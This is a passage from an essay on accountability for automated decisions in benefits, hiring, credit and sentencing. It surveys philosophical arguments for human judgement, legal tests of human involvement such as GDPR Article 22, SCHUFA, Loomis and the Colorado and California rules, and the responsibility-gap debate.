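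Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers this one of the main reasons automated decisions keep harming people. He is especially concerned about explanations and appeals in individual cases, as opposed to expert audits during a system's design. Campaigners have found it much harder to get decision-makers to provide these protections than to reduce statistical differences between groups. The protections have often been missing when governments used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, as in the scandal that brought down the Dutch government. Narayanan also describes a pattern in which vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make every final decision.

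Narayanan imagines a future system that could explain its decisions, accept documents that correct its data and pass unusual cases to a person. In August 2025 he did not think such systems were close. If someone builds one, appeals will become much cheaper and the efficiency objection will be much weaker.

Narayanan also discusses COMPAS, which journalists found wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if they had found no such difference. He doesn't settle the question, but he points out that a defendant could still object to spending time in jail for a crime he might commit in the future. Making the score more accurate would not address that objection.

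### Who may judge

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that machines will eventually make fewer mistakes than people, and look for a reason to keep human judgement that would still hold then. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement of the same kind.
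2. A machine cannot be a defendant or suffer a punishment.
3. Therefore a machine should not judge people, even if it would do so more accurately.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone of theft knows that she could one day be tried under the same law, and they think this makes the verdict an exercise of self-rule. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

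Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end might be to stop judges from favouring people like themselves. A human judge who can never be a defendant has little reason to resist that temptation, but a program with no interests of its own may not have it. On this view, human judges need to be subject to judgement themselves even if AI judges do not.

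The reply works only if another safeguard can do everything that role reversal does. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Whether they are right depends on what mercy is. A program could learn to reduce sentences in the same cases as a merciful judge. That would be enough if mercy is just the shorter sentence, but not if mercy also requires someone to hold back after recognising that she could have been the one on trial.

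For a jury, this argument requires a human to make the decision. A minister who answers to parliament for a robot jury would not be enough, because the minister doesn't judge the defendant. The benefits office is different because the councillors who set an income limit could lose their own income one day and need the benefit. If software only checks whether a household's income is above the limit, people the rule could apply to have arguably already made the judgement.

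### A verdict without reasons

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines that a court orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings after a dispute, and Tom asks why. Two imaginary judges cannot give him the kind of answer he wants. One is a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can calculate what a human judge would have written. The other is a "syntax monster" that predicts it from patterns in earlier texts. Both produce the human judge's opinion word for word, but their real explanations would be about particles or patterns of text, which don't tell Tom why he ought to pay.

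The argument has two premises. The first is that in any legal system worth having, a judge must base a decision on reasons meant to justify it, even if they fail to. The second is that current AI systems reach their outputs through correlations, and perhaps causal inferences, which are not meant to justify anything. If both are true, such systems cannot give a valid judgment, even if they predict perfectly what a good judge would decide.

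Volokh would let a program judge cases if experts found its written opinions persuasive. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a good argument written afterwards does not show that the decision was made for that reason. He also points out that in many cases nobody knows the right result in advance. People accept the result partly because the court reached it by a process they can defend, and he thinks they could not defend a process based on patterns of text in the same way.

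He does not think that human review solves the problem either. A judge who considers the whole case afresh supplies the missing reasons but makes the AI decision redundant. Limiting review to appeals would not save much work, since every losing party could appeal on the ground that the decision had no proper basis. Busy judges might also be tempted to adopt the program's written reasons without thinking the case through.

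One objection is that human reasoning depends on brain cells, which have no concept of justice either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this confuses two levels of description. Brain cells correspond to the circuits in a computer, while a judge's conscious reasoning corresponds to the statistical process that runs on those circuits. He adds that philosophers widely agree that reasoning can't be reduced to brain activity, whereas algorithms can be reduced to activity in circuits.

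This answer is the weakest part of his case. He says elsewhere that he assumes nothing about how human brains work, yet here he needs human reasoning to be irreducible in a way that a machine's processing is not. Suppose a program works through the reasons for each side before it decides, and reliably changes its verdict when one of those reasons turns out to be false. Someone could call this correlation, but it would be harder to insist that the reasons played no part. His objection is much stronger against a program that chooses the verdict first and then writes an opinion to fit it.

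If the argument succeeds, having a human answer for the verdict later isn't enough, because the original decision would still not be based on reasons. But the argument applies more clearly to a predicted verdict than to a predicted fact. Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that the syntax monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, since nobody expects such a forecast to have a moral justification. A model that estimates a household's earnings is more like the economist. The council's income limit provides the reason for stopping the payment, and the model provides only the evidence that the household is above it.

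### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) is about what judges owe defendants and what doctors owe patients. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires another person to bear the decision's moral weight, which means endorsing it for that particular person while understanding what it will do to their life. She argues that an AI system can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. In her view, leaving the decision to an AI system therefore denies the person respect, even if human experts agree that the decision was correct.

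Susienka thinks the people who hand over such decisions also lose something. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her has a reason to keep asking whether the law is right. If software imposes the sentence, she may stop asking, and citizens may come to feel less responsible for the laws they live under.

Some of Susienka's objections to statistics go too far. She writes that probability tells us nothing about any individual case, but a surgeon who learns that a patient has a high chance of dying within a year has learned something important about that patient. Human judges also rely on experience with earlier defendants. In the New York bail study, judges' departures from their usual practice seemed to make their decisions worse, so personal attention does not guarantee a good decision. This does not refute Susienka, who is describing something people deserve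 in addition to a correct result, but providing it may make some decisions worse.

Suppose caseworkers alone would make eight mistakes a day and the model would make five. Keeping the decisions with caseworkers would then mean three more mistakes a day, some of which would leave households without income. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer it to a human judge. She asks societies to recognise what they give up when they use AI, and to decide through public debate where to insist on a human decision.

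Susienka doubts that a human signature would be a good compromise, because people who supervise AI systems are under pressure to accept the output. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that these supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada in which an AI tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign the decision if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy, so agreeing with the tool would be easier than disagreeing. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is very little time to understand how a decision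 will affect someone's life.

Susienka's argument is compatible with using a forecast. A doctor can consult a model, make up her own mind and explain the decision to her patient. But the argument requires a person to adopt the decision as their own before it takes effect, so a manager who defends it at a tribunal months later would be too late.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Many governments have endorsed what they call a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States among them, and describes guidelines under which a person with final authority must be able to review important decisions made by AI. A moral right to a human decision could require more or less than these guidelines do.

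Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right. Susienka misleadingly cites the article as support for the right. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains, Huq examines the possible justifications for it and finds each inadequate. He suggests that people should insist on a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

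A right to a better decision would appeal to a claimant who would rather get the correct answer from a machine than the wrong one from a sympathetic caseworker. But if "better" means only "more accurate on average", that right offers nothing more to a claimant who loses her income through a rare error. If a better decision must also come with reasons and a chance to correct mistakes, someone has to provide them, and the office would have to answer for the decision even though no human had made it.

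For routine decisions about benefits, that seems the more defensible demand. The council has already chosen the rule, and a claimant whose file lists the wrong earnings mainly needs someone to correct it and restore her income quickly. The case for a human decision is stronger when no settled rule applies, or when the decision would change someone's life in a way that no later correction could undo.

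### Which decisions need someone to answer for them

Wang and colleagues show that some predictions need much less justification than others, using the example of a travel agency that uses a model to choose who sees its advertisements. Few people would demand a personal explanation from the agency. Predictions need more justification when the consequences are severe, when people have little choice, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Four features from the arguments above help to identify an accountability problem.

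**Coercion.** The harder it is to refuse or avoid a decision, the more the person making it has to justify it. A defendant can't choose a different court, and a claimant can't apply to a different benefits office.

**Contested values.** People may agree on a defendant's risk but disagree about how much risk justifies jail. Narayanan describes a survey in which the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers suggested that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify anyone that dangerous. Narayanan acknowledges that another method might give a different threshold. Officials therefore have to defend the one they choose. He also cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that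 officials often discover how they rank their values only by choosing between specific policies. A developer who needs that ranking in advance may end up choosing it for them.

A judge has duties to the defendant in court, and a doctor has duties to her own patient. Good average results do not fulfill those duties. A person who is owed such a duty has a claim to an explanation, whereas contested values alone might only require officials to answer to voters.

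An office can discover some errors only if the person affected reports them. If the benefits office wrongly stops a payment, its records may look the same as if the decision had been right. It learns of the mistake only when the claimant produces her payslip. An office that makes appeals difficult will therefore tend to undercount its errors, and any model it trains on its records will learn from those errors.

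The features apply to five decisions as follows.

| Decision | Coercion | Contested values | Duty to this person | Errors only this person can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking an umbrella | None | None | None | None |
| Sepsis alert | Little | How many false alarms to accept | The hospital's duty of care | Few, since medical tests can reveal most |
| Hip operation refused | Considerable if she can't pay for it herself | Length of life against relief from pain | The doctor's duty of care | How much pain she is in and what she hopes to gain |
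| Loan refused | Little if other lenders use different criteria | Profit against fair access to credit | Limited | Mistakes in her financial records |
| Prison sentence | Complete | Deterrence, punishment and mercy | The judge's duty of justice | Circumstances missing from the file |

The umbrella is purely a prediction problem because the commuter decides for herself and bears the result.

A sepsis alert is mostly a prediction problem too. It prompts staff to examine a patient, and having someone approve each alert first would gain nothing. But the hospital chose the software and its alert threshold. If the hospital keeps using a model that misses two-thirds of cases, it has to explain that to the patients and families affected.

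A forecast of how long a patient will live helps a surgeon decide whether to operate on her hip, but it doesn't show how much pain she is in or whether a few good years would be worth months of recovery to her. The patient can tell the surgeon both. The simulated Medicare policy would have postponed operations mostly for people who were going to survive the year, and many of them would therefore have had something important to say. The surgeon should hear it before refusing, so a person has to make this decision, using the forecast as evidence.

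A bank has more freedom because it lends its own money and applicants can usually try elsewhere. An applicant who is refused still needs to know why, because the bank may have confused her debts with someone else's. But if the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, neither of them will find out, and the bank's next model will have no record of the mistake. The applicant can reasonably demand reasons and correction, though it is harder to see why a human must make the decision. That would change if every lender bought the same score, because she could no longer try elsewhere.

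The arguments for a human decision are strongest for a prison sentence, which has all four features. A model might help the judge by estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. But it can't establish how much punishment the crime deserves, and nothing the defendant does after release will show whether the sentence was the right length.

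## When the law treats a score as a decision

When a bank refuses a loan because of a low credit score, it can say that it relied on the credit agency, and the agency can say that the bank made the decision. Laws on automated decisions have to settle whether the applicant has rights against either of them. Under some of these laws, her rights depend on whether a person took part in the decision, and under others on how much the score influenced the result.

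### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies only if there is a decision about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan may leave the applicant's legal rights unchanged but can affect her just as much.

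An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a gap. If a computer produces the score and a bank clerk then refuses everyone who scores badly, the bank can argue that a human decided.

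SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells such scores to banks. A SCHUFA score led a bank to refuse credit to a person known in the court papers as OQ. As Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts, OQ asked the agency for information about the logic behind the score and asked it to erase data. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, treated the weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The dispute reached a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

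The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a score can count as a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a law firm's note, explains that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would owe no explanation, while the bank would owe one without knowing how the agency had calculated the score.

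In the benefits office's five steps, this would make the forecast, rather than the approval, the legal decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. That helps people who never learn that they were refused because of a score.

The court did not say that every score is a decision, and it did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of this by itself. The caseworker in the benefits office accepted 98 of 100 recommendations, but a perfect reviewer would have accepted 95, because only five were wrong. A court would also need to know how the caseworker reached those decisions.

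### What the agency has to explain

A later case about a phone contract made SCHUFA's importance clearer. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a dispute followed over what the company had to tell her.

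In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not.

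If a benefits office had to meet this standard, it could tell the claimant that its file listed her monthly earnings as 1,900, and that the model would have recommended continuing her payments at anything below 1,600. She could then produce a payslip for 1,400. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that someone wrote afterwards to fit the result.

Companies can't refuse to explain a score simply by calling the method a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that companies must disclose the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which then assesses what the person may see.

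### A risk score at sentencing

An American defendant, Eric Loomis, had less success challenging his risk score. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk assessment tool COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score properly because the company behind COMPAS kept its weighting of the facts a trade secret.

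In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence and said judges may consider a COMPAS score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. A judge who uses the score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required written warnings for judges, including that the method is secret and that the scores are based on data about groups.

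Requiring a judge to give reasons besides the score gives a defendant something to challenge on appeal. But a judge who was swayed by the score can usually find other reasons in the file, such as a criminal record or the seriousness of the offence. The judge in this case said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody can test that claim.

### A thousand applicants for one job

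Suppose 1,000 people who meet the formal requirements apply for a job. A vendor's model interviews them by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The employer's software passes the top 50 to two managers, who interview them and hire one. The other 950 are rejected because of their rank, before anyone at the company has read their answers. The employer can truthfully say that people chose the new employee, but no person took part in 95 percent of the rejections.

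Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, describe a way to find such rejections. They draw a decision process as a network in which "sites" hold information, such as a CV or a score, and "channels" turn one piece of information into another. The upstream of a site s is

↑(s) = {s′ : s′ ≥ s},

which means s itself and every site that feeds into it. If no human assessment lies upstream of a rejection, nobody assessed that applicant.

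Brännström and colleagues studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was thinking of buying, and modelled three ways of using it. In the first, the tool removes only applicants who fail a formal requirement, and staff assess everyone else. In the second, the tool's ranking replaces the staff's first scores, but a selection meeting still considers all the candidates. In the third, a cut-off replaces the meeting, and no one considers the people below it, like the 950 here. The tool is the same in all three, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

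These findings come from diagrams and interviews because the municipality had not yet started using the tool. Brännström co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment. But the conclusion about the third arrangement follows from its design and doesn't depend on how staff would have behaved.

People wrote the interview questions and chose the cut-off, but those choices applied to all 1,000 applicants and didn't require looking at any of the 950. Brännström and colleagues also found that the vendor sent a minority of interviews to outside human evaluators without telling the recruiters which ones. If an evaluator had scored 30 of the 950, the employer might argue that those 30 rejections were not solely automated, even though neither the employer nor the applicants knew which they were. The vendor later had to disclose this information.

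The same design makes the rejections hard to defend. Brännström and colleagues list questions for people in each role, including whether the hiring manager can take responsibility for a decision given how it was reached. The manager can't answer that question for candidates below the cut-off. Brännström and colleagues also imagine an appeals assessor who sees that a candidate's hostile answers scored zero, which makes sense, but that the same candidate's highly competent answers also scored low. The assessor notices the oddity but can't find out how the scores arose. An employer in that position would struggle to give the explanation that the CJEU required from Dun & Bradstreet.

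Article 22 should apply to all 950 if software alone scored and rejected them. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision the article covers.

### Tests of human involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The 950 rejections would count as solely automated under this test.

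But meeting it no longer makes the rejections unlawful in principle. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The employer may let the software reject people, but must tell them about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the change removes people's right to meaningful human involvement in all other significant decisions.

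With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if someone had an override button but never used it.

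California's test also depends on what the human reviewer does. *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), an announcement by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, says that businesses using automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules from 1 January 2027. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the definition, which covers technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. A business's use of the technology falls outside this definition if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

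Earlier drafts were broader. One version covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, according to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects public comments and the agency's replies, records complaints that the final wording would let companies avoid the rules by adding minimal human involvement. Some commenters said businesses had already avoided a New York City law on hiring software this way. The agency replied that reviewers must analyse the output and spend the necessary time on it.

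That reply deals with a recruiter who rejects all 950 applicants with one click. Suppose instead that she spends two minutes on each, or almost 32 hours in total. If she understands the scores, considers them alongside the applications and can overrule them, the California rules probably don't apply, even if she follows the ranking all 950 times. The evidence on human reviewers addresses whether people in her position catch many errors.

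### Tests of influence

In 2024, Colorado's legislature instead passed a law that applied when an AI system's output was a "substantial factor" in an important decision. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the state replaced this law before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

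The new test in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is whether the technology "materially influence[s]" a decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, and the law lists ranking and scoring as ways an output can affect it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that this threshold may be lower than the previous one, but that is debatable because the 2024 definition required only that the output be capable of altering the outcome.

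All 950 rejections meet the new test, and would still meet it if the recruiter spent two minutes on each and followed the ranking. The employer must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. An applicant can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, though not the score itself, and can request a human review. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

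The employer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 95 of the 950 asked for one and each took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 32 hours, which an employer might argue is too much. The Act also gives applicants no new right to sue. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary, says that the attorney general enforces the Act and, until 2030, must first give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

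The law also excludes some tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. A language model that summarises each application for a manager might be excluded. But if the summary leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, the manager may reject her, just as if the model had given her a low score.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems rather than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. One example is a system that performs only a preparatory task. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and scoring candidates on their competence is profiling, so a vendor cannot claim the exemption by arguing that its ranking only prepares the managers'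 choice. The vendor that Brännström and colleagues studied accepted that its tool was high-risk.

High-risk status brings duties, including human oversight under Article 14, but it doesn't distinguish between the municipality's three ways of using the tool. Brännström and colleagues argue that the classification should also take account of how the deployer uses a system, since this largely determines the risk. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend Article 22 and postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the current text of both is worth checking.

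### Adding an approval step

The table shows how each test would probably apply to the 950 under three arrangements. The Loomis and intelligence services tests do not govern ordinary hiring, so those rows apply their wording by analogy.

| Test | Nobody looks at the 950 | A recruiter clicks "reject all" without reading | A recruiter spends two minutes on each and follows the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
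| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Applies | Applies | May apply if she draws strongly on the ranking |
| UK general test | Applies | Probably applies | Uncertain |
| UK intelligence services test | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| California | Applies | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| Colorado | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
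| Loomis | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if she has independent reasons |

Under the GDPR, the click makes no difference because European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that token human involvement doesn't count. The last column is harder to judge because a court might not treat the vendor's ranking as a separate decision. SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, whereas a recruitment vendor usually processes applications on the employer's behalf.

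Colorado's test and the AI Act's are the most closely tied to the ranking's influence on the decision, and an employer can't avoid either by adding an approval. The intelligence services test is the easiest to avoid. The general UK test and California's fall in between, since a token approval shouldn't be enough to avoid them but a brief, genuine review might be. Loomis is fairly easy to satisfy because it depends on the reasons a judge gives, and outsiders can't see how much the score influenced the judge.

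A legal test that is hard to avoid doesn't necessarily give people strong rights. Colorado's test covers the most arrangements for individual decisions, but it provides human review only where commercially reasonable. Article 22 covers fewer arrangements but prohibits them unless an exception applies. Liability law separately determines whether a rejected applicant can also get compensation, which plaintiffs are seeking from the hiring software company Workday.

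A score's influence on a decision is a better test than human involvement for whether someone has a right to reasons and correction. An applicant whose file omits five years of experience needs to know about the mistake whether or not a recruiter glanced at her score, and the employer should have to tell her what data it used. A test of human involvement makes more sense if, as Susienka believes, a person must make certain decisions. California's conditions serve that purpose better than merely giving someone the opportunity to press a button, but a recruiter could meet them in two minutes without considering what the rejection would mean for the applicant.

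## Whether AI leaves harms for which no one is responsible

A law can give a rejected applicant someone to ask without settling who was at fault. Some philosophers think that when a machine that has learned for itself harms someone, there may be no one at fault. This is the responsibility gap mentioned earlier.

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that society must either give up machines that learn, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms that it cannot assign to anyone under its traditional ideas of responsibility.

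### From candles to machines that learn

Matthias begins with ordinary products, which come with instructions that describe what they will do. By using a product, the user accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a lift learns. In Matthias's example, the lifts in an office tower adjust to the flow of people by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lifts a bad command. The manufacturer's learning method was sound, but the lifts had since changed their own settings in response to the people using them. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but the lifts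 have to make mistakes before then in order to learn. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this wait.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and they could neither predict nor control the choice. The commander sent the aircraft into action but did not pick the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be responsible for what they do. He believes that in a just war someone must be responsible for each death, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

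The argument in the two papers runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The developers of a learning system cannot predict or control some of its outputs.
3. The organisations and people who use the system cannot predict or control those outputs either.
4. The system itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore, when one of those outputs harms someone, no one is responsible.

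*Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap exists when something that is barely an agent performs an action, no one is responsible for that action, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. This definition distinguishes gaps from harms such as storm damage, for which no one expects anyone to be responsible.

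### Looking for a gap in the benefits office

Matthias's argument is about machines that keep learning while people use them. If the developer stopped training the benefits office's model before selling it, it could have tested the same version that the office now runs. The developer could not have foreseen a particular claimant's score, but it could have estimated how often the model is wrong and for which kinds of household.

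Suppose the company instead retrains the model every month on the caseworker's approvals. On the day described earlier, the caseworker approved at least three wrong recommendations. At that rate, 20 working days would add at least 60 wrong answers to a set of 2,000, all marked as correct. The model might begin to repeat these mistakes without anyone at the company having written them into it. But somebody there decided to treat an approval as proof that the recommendation was right. A competent engineer should see the danger in that before any claimant loses money.

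Matthias states the knowledge condition strictly, so a person is responsible for an action only if he knows the particular facts surrounding it. A manager could then escape responsibility by never opening the model's test results. The more usual version also counts what a person should have known, which removes this excuse and makes the responsibility gap much smaller.

The manager in the benefits office had read the test results and knew the error rate. Matthias argues that this kind of knowledge does not answer the question of responsibility, because even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. But knowing the error rate gives a manager enough reason to allow caseworkers more time or set up a quick appeal. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* describes Himmelreich's similar argument that a military commander may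 have no control over a particular harm done by an autonomous weapon but does control the risk of it.

Sparrow accepts part of this. He says that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. He thinks it becomes impossible to hold anyone responsible only as weapons come to choose their own targets in some fuller sense. A model that estimates a household's earnings is far more like the artillery than like such a weapon.

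Both philosophers considered putting a person in charge of checking the machine. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He says that asking an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because anyone who had the expert would not need the machine. More generally, he says that supervision can be impossible "in principle or for economic reasons". These obstacles are very different, and the one in the benefits office is economic, since the caseworkers could read the files properly if the city paid for more time.

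Sparrow worries about what the person checking can see. He imagines a fighter pilot who decides to fire but relies on a computer to tell friend from foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong. A caseworker who sees only the model's score is in much the same position, although someone designed the screen to show only the score.

A gap is more likely in an office where everyone does their job well. Suppose the company tests the model on local households, the city publicly explains its threshold, and caseworkers have half an hour for each file. An employer's payroll system then confuses two people with the same name, an error no reasonable check would reveal, and a claimant loses a week's income. Probably nobody in the office is to blame. But this is not a gap on Himmelreich's definition, because a careful clerk working without the model would have made the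 same mistake from the same record, and nobody would blame her either.

Demirtas (2025) describes the responsibility gap as inevitable, but neither new nor a problem. The payroll mistake supports the claim that, long before AI, people could suffer harms for which no one was to blame. Whether the gap is a problem depends on who pays for the harm. Matthias says that when an operator on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, society holds no one responsible and shares the cost. In the payroll case, one household bears the cost unless the city repays the household.

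A true responsibility gap requires the model to make a mistake that a human clerk would deserve blame for, such as giving no weight to a clear payslip because of some odd combination of postcode and job title. It also requires that reasonable testing would have missed the fault and that nobody could reasonably have shown the caseworker the payslip. Such a case is possible, but hard to construct in an ordinary office without finding somebody to blame. It is easier to imagine in air combat, where Sparrow expects that decisions will eventually have to be made too quickly for any human.

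### Could the AI itself be responsible?

Sparrow rejects holding the robot itself responsible because he thinks responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would punish a robot that doesn't suffer. He also sets a demanding test for whether a robot suffers. People who discovered that they had punished an innocent robot would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something. A robot that passed would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still risk the loss of a person.

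This does not quite answer Floridi and Sanders, who call an AI system accountable but not responsible. But the modification they count as a sanction is a repair, and the people who make it have to decide what was wrong and who should be told.

Others have proposed legal solutions. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, set out five criteria for giving machines purely legal responsibility, while trying to avoid questions about whether they have minds. *Responsibility Gaps* also describes a proposal by the philosopher Christian List, who compares AI systems with companies. People already hold companies responsible although companies are not human, and List thinks they could do the same with an AI system if it met the conditions for responsibility. If it did not, someone else would have to accept strict liability (liability without fault) for the harm it caused.

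The comparison with companies is useful, but a benefits model lacks a company's money, staff and address. *Responsibility Gaps* points out that an AI system that cannot hold or spend funds cannot pay compensation. A person or organisation could give the model a fund or an insurance policy, but they would then be paying for its mistakes.

### Four ways to lose sight of who is responsible

Goetze traces the responsibility gap to three sources: designers are causally distant from the harm, large teams leave each member with less agency, and nobody can fully predict how an autonomous system will behave. Matthias's argument rests mainly on this unpredictability. Causal distance and large teams also complicate investigations of ordinary software.

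In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated them for machine learning.

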